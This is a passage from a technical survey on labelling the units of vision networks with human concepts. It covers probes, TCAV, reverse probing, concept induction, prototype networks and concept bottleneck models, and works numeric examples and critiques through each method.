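The result resembles an OR formula, but it has a name people already use and counts as one term however many labels it combines. Anything missing from those labels is also missing from the result, so the "animal" mask leaves out the lizards if annotators never labelled them.

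WordNet groups things by what they are, while a vision network may group them by how they look. WordNet can generalize cats and dogs to "animal", but its narrowest category containing a cradle, a bus and a fire escape would be something like "artefact", which doesn't identify the rails they share.

### More descriptions from the same labels

Logic and WordNet both allow richer descriptions from existing annotation. Mu and Andreas described non-blue water and sports fields using only Broden's masks. Once people have outlined water, the richer description takes only computing time, so richer semantic feedback does not always require more annotation.

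How much a logical formula can add to a single label depends on whether the labels overlap. Some segmentation datasets give each pixel exactly one label. La Rosa and Gilpin tested two of these, a set of street scenes with 25 concepts and a version of ADE20K with 847. In such datasets, "A AND B" is always empty and "A AND NOT B" is the same as "A", so the only useful formulas are lists joined by OR. Broden's labels overlap, which makes AND and NOT useful too, and the extra term can require little annotation work. For example, "water AND NOT blue" and "table AND dining room" each combine a hand-drawn mask with a colour or scene label.

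No formula, however, can separate two pixels that have the same labels. In the toy strip, pixels 4, 5 and 8 are labeled only "river", but the unit fires only on the first two. Any formula must include all three or none, so 0.83 is the highest score possible with these labels. La Rosa and Gilpin write that the best score would approach 1 if formulas had no length limit, but that is true only if the labels distinguish every pixel where the unit fires from every pixel where it does not. A higher score for the strip would require a new label, such as "rapids", that applies to pixel 8 but not to pixels 4 and 5, or the reverse.

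Mu and Andreas acknowledge that a feature absent from the annotated dataset cannot appear in an explanation. To get "vertical rails" into a formula, someone would have to outline rails in the probing images or find another source of masks for them. La Rosa and Gilpin use the second option in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), computing the same kinds of formula on model-generated masks.

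## Image-level attributes: probes, reverse probes and concept examples

To find a unit that detects vertical rails, sorting the probing images by whether they contain rails is quicker than outlining every rail. These image-level labels do not record where the rails are, but they can still show whether a network's activations carry information about a concept, and several methods use them to name units.

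### A sparse set of activations for each attribute

Escorcia, Niebles and Ghanem (2015), in *On the Relationship between Visual Attributes and Convolutional Networks*, asked whether a network trained only to recognise objects also learns attributes such as "furry", "wet" and "striped". They ran AlexNet on 9,600 ImageNet photographs that were already labelled for the presence or absence of 25 attributes.

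Their building block is smaller than a unit. They treat each value in each activation map as a separate "node", so a unit with a 13 × 13 map contributes 169 nodes. AlexNet has about 660,000 nodes in total. If $x_i$ is the list of all node values for image $i$, and $l_{ij}$ is 1 when the image has attribute $j$ and 0 otherwise, the method finds the weights $w_j$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \left(w_j^\top x_i - l_{ij}\right)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert w_j \rVert_1 \leq \mu.$$

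The constraint limits the sum of the absolute weights, which forces most of them to zero. Escorcia and colleagues call the nodes with nonzero weights "attribute centric nodes". The limit $\mu$ controls how many of these nodes there are.

They measure success by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random image with the attribute gets a higher score than a random image without it. Suppose two images of furry animals score 9 and 7, and three other images score 8, 3 and 1. The furry animal scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

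With $\mu = 200$, the method kept about 1.2% of the nodes on average and reproduced the labels almost perfectly. This is weak evidence, because the method had 660,000 nodes to choose from and only 9,600 images to fit. At the strictest setting, which kept about 3,000 nodes, the AUC was 51%, about what guessing would achieve, although Escorcia and colleagues call it "quite high".

The results on new images are better evidence. The table gives their AUC in per cent, and that of ordinary linear classifiers that each used only one of AlexNet's last three layers.

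| Attributes | Selected nodes, all layers | fc6 only | fc7 only | fc8 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 colours | 90.5 | 88.1 | 89.6 | 87.5 |
| 8 textures | 87.7 | 84.3 | 83.9 | 85.5 |
| 2 patterns | 86.7 | 87.6 | 86.9 | 85.9 |
| 4 shapes | 88.8 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 89.0 |
| All 25 | 89.0 | 87.2 | 87.7 | 86.9 |

AlexNet therefore contains a lot of information about attributes that nobody trained it to recognise. After adjusting for layer size, about 60% of the selected nodes were in the last three layers, although those selected for colours such as blue and orange also included early-layer nodes.

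Escorcia and colleagues then tested whether the network needs these nodes to recognise objects. They set the nodes for all 25 attributes to zero and, for comparison, did the same to an equal number of random nodes in each layer. Removing the attribute nodes reduced accuracy more, in some cases by over 20%. Once $\mu$ reached about 100, the attribute nodes made up a fifth of the network, and removing them left it unable to recognise objects.

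They also removed the nodes for a few attributes at a time. Without the nodes for "black", "brown" and "furry", the network did much worse on Chesapeake Bay retrievers and gazelles but not on bathtubs or chains. Removing "gray", "metallic" and "shiny" made it much worse on cranes and police vans but hardly changed its performance on hamsters and weasels. But removing "green", "red", "orange" and "yellow" left the American chameleon, a lizard that is usually green, among the least affected classes.

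Random nodes are also a lenient comparison. AlexNet turns negative values into zero, so many randomly chosen nodes are probably inactive on most photographs, and removing them would change little. A stricter test would remove nodes that are equally active but unrelated to the attributes.

### Probes and concept directions

A probe is a classifier that predicts labels from a network's activations, and a linear probe can only use a weighted sum of those activations. According to Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas, the original linear probes predicted the network's own class labels, with one probe per layer, and probes on deeper layers were more accurate. Net2Vec's classification version applies the same idea to predicting concepts.

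TCAV starts with a linear probe. To test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", it works as follows:

1. Run photographs of striped things and a batch of random photographs through the network, and record their activations in one layer.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped examples, is the concept activation vector $v$.
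3. For each zebra photograph, calculate how the zebra score $h$ would change if the layer's activations $f(x)$ moved slightly along $v$. This sensitivity is $S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$.
4. Report the share of zebra photographs for which $S(x)$ is positive.

Suppose a layer has two units and $v$ is (0.8, 0.6). For one photograph, the gradient of the zebra score is (2, −1), so the sensitivity is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0. For another, the gradient is (0.5, −1), so the sensitivity is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. Only the first photograph counts in favour of stripes, so the TCAV score for the two is 0.5. The score uses only the signs of the sensitivities, so a class that depends slightly on stripes in every photograph would score 1.

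Even a random set of photographs produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random photographs each time. They keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, this test removed "dotted", which had a high score for zebras.

Concepts that passed included "red" for fire engines and "Siberian husky" for dogsleds. The "female" concept was highly relevant to "apron", although gender was not among the network's classes. Thirty photographs per concept were enough to find that arms mattered to "dumbbell".

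Kim and colleagues also tested a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Its prediction of the mildest grade was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with more serious disease. The network also tended to grade mild cases as moderate, so the concept score pointed to a plausible cause of a known error. Finding it required example images of that aneurysm, which a general dataset such as Broden does not have.

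A small set of examples can also define a concept that the user did not intend. When Kim and colleagues trained a vector on photographs of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes, the top three were pinstripes, presumably because the vector had encoded the executives' suits. Sorting other images this way is an easy way to check what a set of examples has in common.

### Predicting the representation from the attributes

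A linear probe tests one concept at a time and can miss a combination that the network represents clearly. Laina and colleagues illustrate this with images that are red or blue and show a square or a circle. Suppose that a network's representation has two numbers, which place the images in four tight groups:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | red squares | blue circles |
| **Bottom** | blue squares | red circles |

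A vertical line separates squares from circles, so a linear probe for shape is 100% accurate, but no straight line separates red from blue. Because the layout is symmetrical, a color probe trained in the usual way gives every image even odds, and Laina and colleagues put its accuracy at 50%, although a line that cut off one corner would classify three of the four groups correctly. Yet each group contains only one shape and one color, so a person could easily name all four.

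Their method, quantized reverse probing, predicts in the opposite direction. It first sorts the representations into $K$ clusters with k-means, then trains a linear model to predict an image's cluster from its full list of attributes. The result is an estimate of the mutual information between clusters and attributes:

$$I = H(\text{cluster}) - H(\text{cluster} \mid \text{attributes}).$$

$H(\text{cluster})$ is the entropy of the clusters, which measures how uncertain an image's cluster is before its labels are known. The second term is the uncertainty that remains once the labels are known. With four equally common clusters, the initial uncertainty is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits.

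| Labels supplied | Remaining uncertainty | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| colour and shape | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| shape only | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| colour only | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| neither | 2 bits | 0 bits |

A linear model can reach the full 2 bits because it scores each cluster separately. The score for the red-square cluster adds one point for "red" and one for "square", so a red square scores 2 for that cluster, 1 for each of the two clusters that match on one attribute, and 0 for the blue-circle cluster. Larger weights make the prediction as certain as desired.

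The score also depends on the annotation. If nobody had labelled colour, the same network would seem half as interpretable.

Laina and colleagues cannot measure the remaining uncertainty directly from real data, so they use the model's average cross-entropy loss on held-out images. Apart from sampling error, this loss is never lower than the true uncertainty, so the method tends to underestimate the mutual information. The result also depends on the number of clusters, $K$, because more clusters mean more information to predict. Comparisons between networks therefore need the same $K$, usually 1,000.

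Reverse probes can also miss clusters that depend on a combination of attributes. If one cluster held red squares and blue circles while another held the remaining images, a linear model could not predict the cluster from colour and shape, even though together they determine it. Laina and colleagues would probably accept this result, since they want a high score to mean that the groups make sense to a person.

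### Expert classifiers and a ranking of networks

Laina and colleagues wanted to probe self-supervised networks on ImageNet's training photographs, which have one human label each. They supplied the other attributes with "experts", mostly networks that had learned from other labelled datasets. Together, these provided about 1,340 further attributes:

- 782 objects and background regions, such as "person" and "sky", from a detector and a segmentation model
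- 365 scene types and 102 scene attributes
- 23 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours
- 13 others, covering text, sentiment and photographic style

The detector and the segmentation model both locate what they find, but the method records only whether each category appears in the image, so their labels also become image-level attributes.

The table shows some results for ResNet-50 networks. Linear accuracy, the usual measure of a self-supervised network, is how well a linear probe predicts ImageNet's classes. The third column gives the mutual information, normalised to a scale from 0 to 100, and the fourth gives the share of images whose cluster the reverse probe predicted correctly.

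| Training method | Linear accuracy | Normalised mutual information | Clusters predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v3 | 74.6% | 71.5 | 59.6% |
| OBoW | 73.8% | 71.5 | 57.3% |
| DeepCluster-v2, shorter training | 74.3% | 70.9 | 58.9% |
| BYOL | 74.4% | 70.5 | 58.4% |
| SeLa-v2 | 71.8% | 70.0 | 58.5% |
| SwAV, longer training | 75.3% | 68.8 | 55.7% |
| DINO | 75.3% | 68.7 | 55.3% |
| MoCo-v1 | 60.6% | 55.9 | 34.4% |
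| Trained with ImageNet labels | not given | 83.2 | 76.2% |

The two measures mostly agree across all the networks, but SwAV and DINO rank first on linear accuracy and lower on mutual information. Methods that group images into clusters during training generally did better than their linear accuracy would predict. Laina and colleagues considered whether a test based on clusters favours such methods, and pointed out that MoCo-v3, which does not use clusters, still ranked first.

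ImageNet's own labels are among the attributes, and they account for most of MoCo-v3's score. With those labels alone it scored 67.7, and adding textures lowered the estimate by 0.4. Extra attributes cannot reduce the true mutual information, so the drop is an estimation error, probably because the linear model fitted chance patterns. MoCo-v1 scored 47.7 with the labels alone, and adding either scenes or materials raised its score by 2.9. MoCo-v3 seems to group photographs by something close to ImageNet's classes, although it was trained without the labels, while MoCo-v1 seems to group them more by setting and surface.

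The extra attributes also revealed distinctions that ImageNet's labels don't capture. One network had two clusters that both matched the label "French horn", and the difference became clear only after the experts supplied the attribute "person". With class labels alone, the split would have looked like a mistake.

### Naming units without masks

Laina and colleagues describe clusters of images rather than individual units. Other methods use image-level labels to name units, as Network Dissection does with masks.

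*Neural Network Interpretation via Fine-Grained Textual Summarization* (Guo, Anderson and colleagues, 2019) names a network's units with phrases from captions. The Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset has five captions per photograph, and a program extracted 9,649 phrases from them, such as "yellow throat" and "red eye". For each phrase and each unit in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50, the method adds up the unit's average activation over all photographs whose captions contain the phrase. It then multiplies the sum by a weight that is larger for distinctive phrases, since a common one like "small bird" would otherwise get a high total just because it appears often.

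If a unit fires on a bird's head, every phrase in the caption gets equal credit, including those about wings and feet. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the dataset to correct it. Yellow heads appear with many kinds of wing, so over thousands of photographs "yellow head" should accumulate more credit than any particular description of a wing. They chose not to use the dataset's marked body parts because few other datasets have them.

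To test whether the correction works, they used the phrase scores to combine the units' maps and checked whether the peak of the combined map fell near the right body part. The table shows how often the distance from the peak to that part was within a given fraction of the bird's size.

| Method | Within 0.1 | Within 0.2 | Within 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random location | 3.1% | 12.6% | 28.3% |
| Same scores for every phrase | 8.5% | 28.1% | 47.5% |
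| Learned scores | 12.2% | 38.7% | 60.9% |

The middle row is the important comparison because it shows the results of choosing the location where the network is most active, regardless of the phrase. The learned scores improve on it by 4 to 13 percentage points, so captions without locations carry some information about where a feature is. At the strictest distance, though, the method still missed the right part almost nine times out of ten.

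In *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) use class labels instead. Their method, INVERT, averages each unit's map and labels the unit with the concept that has the highest AUC. They ran it on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 1,000 classes, and added 473 broader categories from WordNet without extra labelling. Like Compositional Explanations, INVERT can join labels with AND, OR and NOT.

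A minimum size for the concept changes the name. For unit 88 of a ResNet-18, Bykov and colleagues found:

| Minimum share of images | Name | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| none | recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck | 0.96 |
| 0.5% | recreational vehicle OR truck, but not pickup | 0.92 |
| 1% | public transport OR motor vehicle, but not car | 0.82 |

The first name has an AUC of 0.96, but it covers only 150 of the 50,000 photographs. The unit responds more strongly to about 4% of the others, roughly 2,000 photographs, than to a typical photograph from these three classes. Some of those 2,000 may show similar vehicles. AUC doesn't take the sizes of the two groups into account, so when a concept is rare, a high AUC is weak evidence that most of the unit's strong responses are to that concept.

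INVERT also reports whether a unit's activations differ significantly between images with and without the concept, which Network Dissection does not do. However, the usual cut-off of 0.05 is lenient for a concept chosen as the best match among 1,473 labels. If a unit's activity were unrelated to all of them, about 74 would pass by chance on average.

The output units of a classifier have known meanings, so they are a good test of whether a method names units correctly. INVERT named 73% to 87% of them correctly in three ImageNet classifiers, compared with about 19% for Network Dissection. These units produce one number per image, which suits INVERT better than Network Dissection, which was built to compare regions. For two segmentation models, whose outputs are maps, the two methods were nearly equal, at 95% to 99%.

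In their work on crowd-sourced evaluation, Oikarinen and colleagues compared the methods on hidden units by measuring how well each name predicted a unit's activation over all of ImageNet's validation images. A vision-language model judged which images matched the name. In a late layer of ResNet-50, the average correlation was 0.19 for INVERT with a single label and 0.12 for Network Dissection. They attribute the low scores of Broden-based methods to Broden's vocabulary, which lacks the animal species that such units detect. For these networks, image-level labels were more useful than Broden's outlines because they covered the right concepts. However, the measure ignores location, so it doesn't capture the main advantage of outlines. Oikarinen and colleagues also expect Network Dissection to do better on early layers and on networks trained on scenes.

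### Concept induction

Many scene datasets list the objects in each photograph. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) presents concept induction, a method that uses such lists to name units. For each unit, the positive examples are the images that produce at least 80% of its maximum activation, and the negative examples are those that produce at most 20%. A search program then looks for a description that fits the positives and excludes the negatives, using a hierarchy of about 2 million classes derived from Wikipedia.

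*Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) maps annotated objects to classes in the hierarchy by exact spelling, so an annotated "door" becomes the class "door". It leaves out the scene label, so a kitchen is described only by the objects in it.

In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025) applied the method to a network trained on ten scene categories from the SUN2012 dataset. They named the 64 units of a late layer, then tested each name on up to 100 pictures from Google Images. They confirmed a name if at least 80% of the pictures in the main test activated the unit. They confirmed 32 names, compared with 19 in the earlier study on ADE20K, and 29 of the 32 also passed a significance test on the remaining pictures.

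Testing names on new images is a strength, because the search can produce good scores too easily. The program rates a description by its coverage, the share of positive and negative images it classifies correctly. If a unit had 20 positive and 600 negative images, a description that matched none of them would score 600/620, or 0.97. The confirmed names scored between 0.89 and 0.998.

The 80% criterion is also weaker than it looks, because pictures found for other names activated the same units between 23% and 78% of the time. Any response above zero appears to count as activation, since a unit's median response to the other pictures is above zero only where more than half of them activated it. "Crosswalk" is a convincing name, because 81% of its own pictures activated the unit and only 23% of the others did. "Fence" is less convincing, at 99% and 78%. One of the two units named "cars" had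 rates of 98% and 73% and failed the significance test.

### Attributes that occur together

Six of the 32 confirmed units are named "snowy mountain", which is also one of the ten scene categories. Others are named "toilet", "toilet tissue" and "bidet". These units may detect three different objects, or they may all detect bathrooms. The object lists cannot show which, because the three objects tend to appear in the same photographs. The Google pictures help only if they show an object outside a bathroom, such as a roll of toilet tissue on a plain background.

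The same problem affects Escorcia and colleagues' finding that attributes which often appear together, such as "furry" and "brown", share nodes. They suggest that the network may encode such attributes jointly for efficiency. But if two attributes had identical labels on every image, the method would solve the same equation for both and select the same nodes, whatever the network had learned. Partly overlapping labels should also make shared nodes more likely.

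Separating the attributes requires photographs that show one without the other, such as white rabbits and brown leather, not more photographs of the usual kind. In TCAV, the user can choose such photographs or change what the concept is compared with. Kim and colleagues trained "striped" against dotted and meshed textures instead of random photographs, which removes whatever the three textures have in common.

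Masks can separate a toilet from the tissue beside it, but they can't distinguish "furry" from "brown" on a brown dog, because both attributes cover the same pixels.

### Information that the network does not use

Like Net2Vec's vectors, a probe can find information that the network does not use. It can also infer an attribute from other information. AlexNet's final layer, fc8, consists of scores for 1,000 object classes, yet a linear classifier predicted the 25 attributes from those scores with an AUC of 86.9%, close to the 89.0% from all layers. A probe that seems to detect "furry" could therefore be relying largely on evidence that the photograph shows a retriever.

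A control task can measure this effect. A researcher invents an attribute and assigns it to object classes by coin flip, so that, for example, every retriever has it and no gazelle does. Because the attribute is arbitrary, a probe can predict it on new photographs only by recognising the classes. If the probe did as well on invented attributes as on "furry", its success on "furry" would not be evidence that the network represents fur. Kim and colleagues' repeated runs are a related check, showing how much a TCAV score depends on the choice of random photographs.

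Interventions test more directly whether a model uses a concept. Escorcia and colleagues removed nodes, while TCAV calculates the effect of a very small change in the activations along a direction that represents the concept. That direction comes from a probe, however, so moving along it may also change things other than the concept.

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks whose behaviour they could check independently. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word printed on each picture. The word always matched the picture in one training set and was wrong at progressively higher rates in the others. A network that relied on the words would do badly on pictures without them, so accuracy on those pictures showed what each network had learned to use.

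In the images that defined the caption concept, the printed word was intact and all the other pixels were shuffled. The label still applied to the whole image, but only the word was left to learn from, so this supplied the concept's location without a drawn mask.

The TCAV scores closely matched the accuracy test. All four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption to recognise cabs. For cucumbers, the score for the picture rose as the captions became less reliable, and so did accuracy on pictures without captions. Kim and colleagues also showed heatmaps from two of the networks to 50 crowd workers and asked how important the picture and the caption were. The workers identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

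## Networks trained to use named concepts

Researchers can also build concepts into a network during training. Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas claim that interpretable-by-design methods need no external annotation and therefore give no semantic feedback. This fits the prototype networks, which are seven of the eleven such methods they list, but not Concept Whitening. Their survey's table also omits concept bottleneck models, which learn from labelled concepts and had been introduced three years earlier.

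### Prototypes: pictures without names

In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) trained a network called ProtoPNet to recognise birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of the training photographs.

1. A CNN turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid with a list of numbers, or vector, in each cell.
2. The network compares every cell with its prototypes, which are learned vectors of the same length. It has 10 for each of 200 species.
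3. For each prototype, it keeps only the closest cell. If the squared distance is $d^2$, the similarity score is $\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant.
4. A final layer multiplies the scores by weights and adds them up for each species.

Training pulls part of each photograph towards a prototype of its own species and pushes all parts away from the prototypes of other species. The program then replaces each prototype with the nearest vector from a training photograph of the same species, so every prototype has a real image patch to illustrate it.

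In one example, a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.95 against a prototype of its own species (a squared distance of about 0.02) and 1.45 against one of Brewer's sparrow (about 0.31). The researchers describe both prototypes as heads, but the network has no label for "head" because it was trained with species labels and no part labels. The researchers did use the dataset's bounding boxes to crop the photographs. They did not use Broden to test what the units meant, because it may lack the concepts that distinguish one bird species from another.

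Later prototype networks have not solved the naming problem. In *This looks like what?*, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 papers and found that viewers still cannot tell from a match whether the network compared shape, colour or texture. Some newer networks show several patches per prototype, which makes the common pattern clearer, but the viewer must still work out what it is. One recent network separates out colour but leaves shape and texture unexplained.

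Interpretable Convolutional Filters have the same limitation. Their training loss compares each filter's activation maps with template masks that each peak at one location. This rewards a filter for firing at one spot on its class of object instead of at several, but the templates do not identify that spot as a head or a wing. The method's inventors used Network Dissection to check what the filters represented.

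### Concept Whitening

Network Dissection's rotation experiment mixed units at random and lost most of the detectors. Concept Whitening instead learns a rotation that gives each chosen concept its own axis, or unit. It replaces a layer's activations $z$ with

$$z' = Q^\top W(z - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is their average, $W$ removes the correlations between units and gives them equal variance, and $Q$ is a rotation. Any rotation preserves those two properties, so the program can choose the one that makes images of airplanes score high on the first axis, images of beds on the second, and so on.

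Chen, Bei and Rudin took their concept images from MS COCO, a collection in which people had drawn boxes around 80 kinds of object. They cropped out the objects and used the crops alongside the scene photographs that the network was learning to classify. One extra pass over the training data was enough to convert an existing network, and accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original. The new axes generally separated their concepts better than TCAV's vectors or the best single filters of ordinary networks.

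An axis can still fail to represent the concept it is named after. When the researchers applied the method to the second layer of a network, the "airplane" axis responded to white or grey objects on a blue background, while in the sixteenth layer it responded to airplanes. The concept images were the same for both layers, but the early layer could not represent anything as complex as an airplane.

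Removing all correlations may also be too strict, as the researchers acknowledge, because some concepts, such as "airplane" and "sky", really do occur together.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model predicts labelled concepts first and uses only those predictions to choose a class. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write this as

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}),$$

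where $x$ is the image, $\hat{c}$ is the list of predicted concepts and $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class. To build one, a designer resizes a layer so that it has one unit per concept and trains each unit on that concept's labels. The names come from the labels, so nobody has to identify the units afterwards.

For the Caltech-UCSD Birds photographs, Koh and colleagues used 112 of the 312 attributes. Single crowd workers had supplied the original labels, which were noisy, so the researchers took a majority vote within each species. If most crows had black wings, every crow counted as black-winged. They then compared three ways to train the model:

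| Training | What the species predictor learns from | Species error | Attribute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | true attributes | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | attributes predicted by an already trained $g$ | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | predicted attributes, while $g$ and $f$ train together | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network | image features, without attribute labels | 17.5% | 9.3%, using linear probes |

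Joint training minimises the species loss plus $\lambda$ times the attribute losses. A small $\lambda$ lets the network's attribute predictions deviate from the annotations when that improves its species predictions.

The bottleneck made bird recognition less accurate, but on knee X-rays, joint and sequential bottleneck models were slightly more accurate than a standard network. The X-ray concepts were signs of arthritis, such as bone spurs. Radiologists use these signs to assign the grade that the model predicts, so the concepts suit the task unusually well.

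### Correcting a bird's wing colour

A user can change a predicted concept and see how the class prediction changes. Suppose a model gives a bird the scores in the middle column below, where a positive score means the attribute is probably present. The model predicts species B, but the user can see the wings are black.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| black wing | −0.5 | 3 |
| brown wing | 1.5 | −3 |
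| curved beak | 2 | 2 |
| **Species A** = black − 0.5 × brown + 0.5 × beak | −0.25 | 5.5 |
| **Species B** = brown − 0.5 × black | 1.75 | −4.5 |

The user's answer changes all the wing colours at once. In their sequential and joint models, Koh and colleagues set the score of a present attribute to the 95th percentile of its training scores and the score of an absent attribute to the 5th percentile. In this example, those values are 3 and −3. The prediction then switches to species A.

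In their simulations, such corrections substantially improved accuracy on birds, though a large gain required correcting several groups of attributes. On X-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. But when joint training put too much weight on the grade, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error. Koh and colleagues point out that the bird results are optimistic, because they assume that users never misidentify an attribute and that all birds of a species share the same ones.

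### Concept labels from other images

The task images do not need concept labels if the network can learn the concepts from another dataset. In *Contextual Semantic Interpretability*, Marcos, Fong and colleagues (2020) used a network with a bottleneck of 102 attributes to predict how scenic people would find British landscapes. They trained it to recognise the attributes on the SUN Attributes dataset and to predict the ratings on a separate collection of photographs.

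In *Semantic Bottleneck Layers*, Losch, Fritz and Schiele similarly trained a layer of named concepts for a network that outlines objects in street scenes. They chose 70 relevant concepts, including materials and parts such as a lamp's shade, from Broden+, a collection with pixel-level masks. They trained one channel for each concept, inserted the new layer into the network and retrained the layers after it. For comparison, they built a bottleneck that needed no annotations and allowed only one active channel at each location.

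Both kinds of bottleneck preserved the network's performance. A score from 0 to 1 measured how well the channels matched labelled concepts. For parts of objects, the supervised bottleneck raised this score from under 0.1 to over 0.3. The annotation-free bottleneck did especially well on the 19 classes that the network was already learning to outline, where the score rose from 0.05 to over 0.4 in one layer. The extra masks therefore helped most with concepts finer than the training classes.

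Because the concepts these channels were trained on are known, the channels can also be used to test naming by IoU. For a channel trained on a person's hair, "torso" and "painted" had the highest IoU. On a score that also counts agreement on where a concept is absent, "person" and "hair" were highest, at 0.57 and 0.55. These scores suggest a much closer match than there is, because a channel that never fires would score almost 0.5 for a small concept.

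### Label-free bottlenecks

Label-free bottlenecks replace human concept labels with two pretrained models. For each class name, a language model lists visual features that might help to recognise the class. A vision-language model then scores how well every training image matches each feature, and the bottleneck learns to reproduce those scores. People still supply the class labels, and the vision-language model was trained on images paired with text.

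Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, mention language models as a cheap source of concept labels. But a list generated from class names alone reflects what is typically written about a class, and may include features that are not visible in the photographs. Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, criticise such lists and replace the concept layer with a generated caption. Their classifier receives just the caption's text, so visual information can reach it only through words. However, the captioning model can still recognise the species and write its name in the caption.

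### Leakage

A named unit can carry information that its name does not cover. Suppose two equally common species both have black wings. The label "black wing" applies to both, but a network might score one species at 0.90 and the other at 0.99 for this concept. The class predictor could then tell the species apart by a difference unrelated to whether their wings are black.

This is leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage by comparing mutual information:

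$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y).$$

The predicted concept $\hat{C}_i$ contains more information about the class $Y$ than the true concept $C_i$. In the example, the label gives 0 bits about the species and the score gives 1 bit.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes hard bottlenecks, which round each score to yes or no. Rounding would remove the leak in the example, but it is less effective when every bird of a species has the same attribute labels. Each species then has its own pattern of 112 yes-or-no values, and a network that recognises the species can reproduce the pattern without detecting any of the attributes.

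*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so that they carry no information about the class, and retraining the model. If the retrained model can still predict the class, the concept layer must be passing on other information. A second test replaces the predicted concepts with the true ones and checks whether accuracy falls. The paper reports that the label-free bottleneck "leaks strongly", because its class predictor uses class information in the continuous scores, while the paper's own model shows no sign of leakage.

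### Where accuracy on birds comes from

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, used classifiers to predict the species in each photograph from the attributes that annotators had recorded for it. The best classifier was right 37.5% of the time, whereas bottleneck models often exceed 70%. The annotations are noisy, so 37.5% is not a strict limit, but it is unclear where the bottleneck models' additional accuracy comes from.

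The class predictor may bypass the concept scores. Concept embedding models, a common variant, allow this by design because the class predictor receives a mixture of two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", instead of a single score. The audit compared each model's accuracy with what a linear classifier could achieve from the scores alone.

| Model | Attribute labels | Species accuracy | From scores alone |
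|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | one set per species | 72.6% | 69.0% |
| Concept embedding | one set per species | 76.9% | 69.7% |
| Concept bottleneck | one set per photograph | 58.2% | 57.2% |
| Concept embedding | one set per photograph | 67.5% | 52.2% |

A user who inspects the embedding model's scores therefore misses part of what determines its prediction. The ordinary bottleneck relies mostly on its scores, but these may not correspond to the attributes they are named after. Saralajew and colleagues investigated this by limiting how much of the photograph each score could depend on.

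| Area behind each score | Attribute accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|
| most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

With patches of 33 pixels, species accuracy fell close to the level achievable from the true attributes, while the attribute predictions remained fairly accurate. Much of the species information in the unrestricted scores must therefore come from a wider view of the bird or its surroundings. The comparison is inexact because the networks also differ in other ways.

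Even small patches can come from the wrong part of the bird. When a majority vote gave every photograph of a species the same labels, the strongest response was near the correct part for 80% of head attributes but only 18% of body attributes. The head identifies the species well, so the network used it to predict attributes of the body, wings and tail too. With the dataset's better labels for each photograph, which the vote had discarded, the figures were 59% for the head and 46% for the body, although tails and legs stayed below 10%.

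Blurring the relevant body part is a more direct test. In the embedding model, this lowered the attribute's score by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. Label-free bottlenecks have a similar problem. Saralajew and colleagues cite a study by Jeon and colleagues in which concept scores kept 87–90% of their value after the researchers deleted the concept's region. If a "black wing" score doesn't depend on the wing, correcting it has an unpredictable effect.

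Leakage is not always a fault, because a model with an incomplete concept list may need other information to be accurate. Saralajew and colleagues accept this, but they object to crediting the named concepts with accuracy that comes from elsewhere.

### Labels during training and labels afterwards

Labels supplied during training can make a network represent a concept it might not otherwise learn. On X-rays, Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models predicted the concepts with a typical error of 0.53. The best linear probe on a standard network used the same kind of label and had a typical error of 0.68.

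The corresponding result on birds, an attribute error of about 3% for the bottleneck compared with 9%, is weaker evidence. The standard network misidentified 17.5% of the birds. If the species it confused differed on a fifth of their attributes, looking up the attributes of each predicted species would give an error of only 3.5%, about the same as the bottleneck's, without any attribute training. The X-ray result does not have this weakness, because radiologists had labelled the concepts separately for each image.

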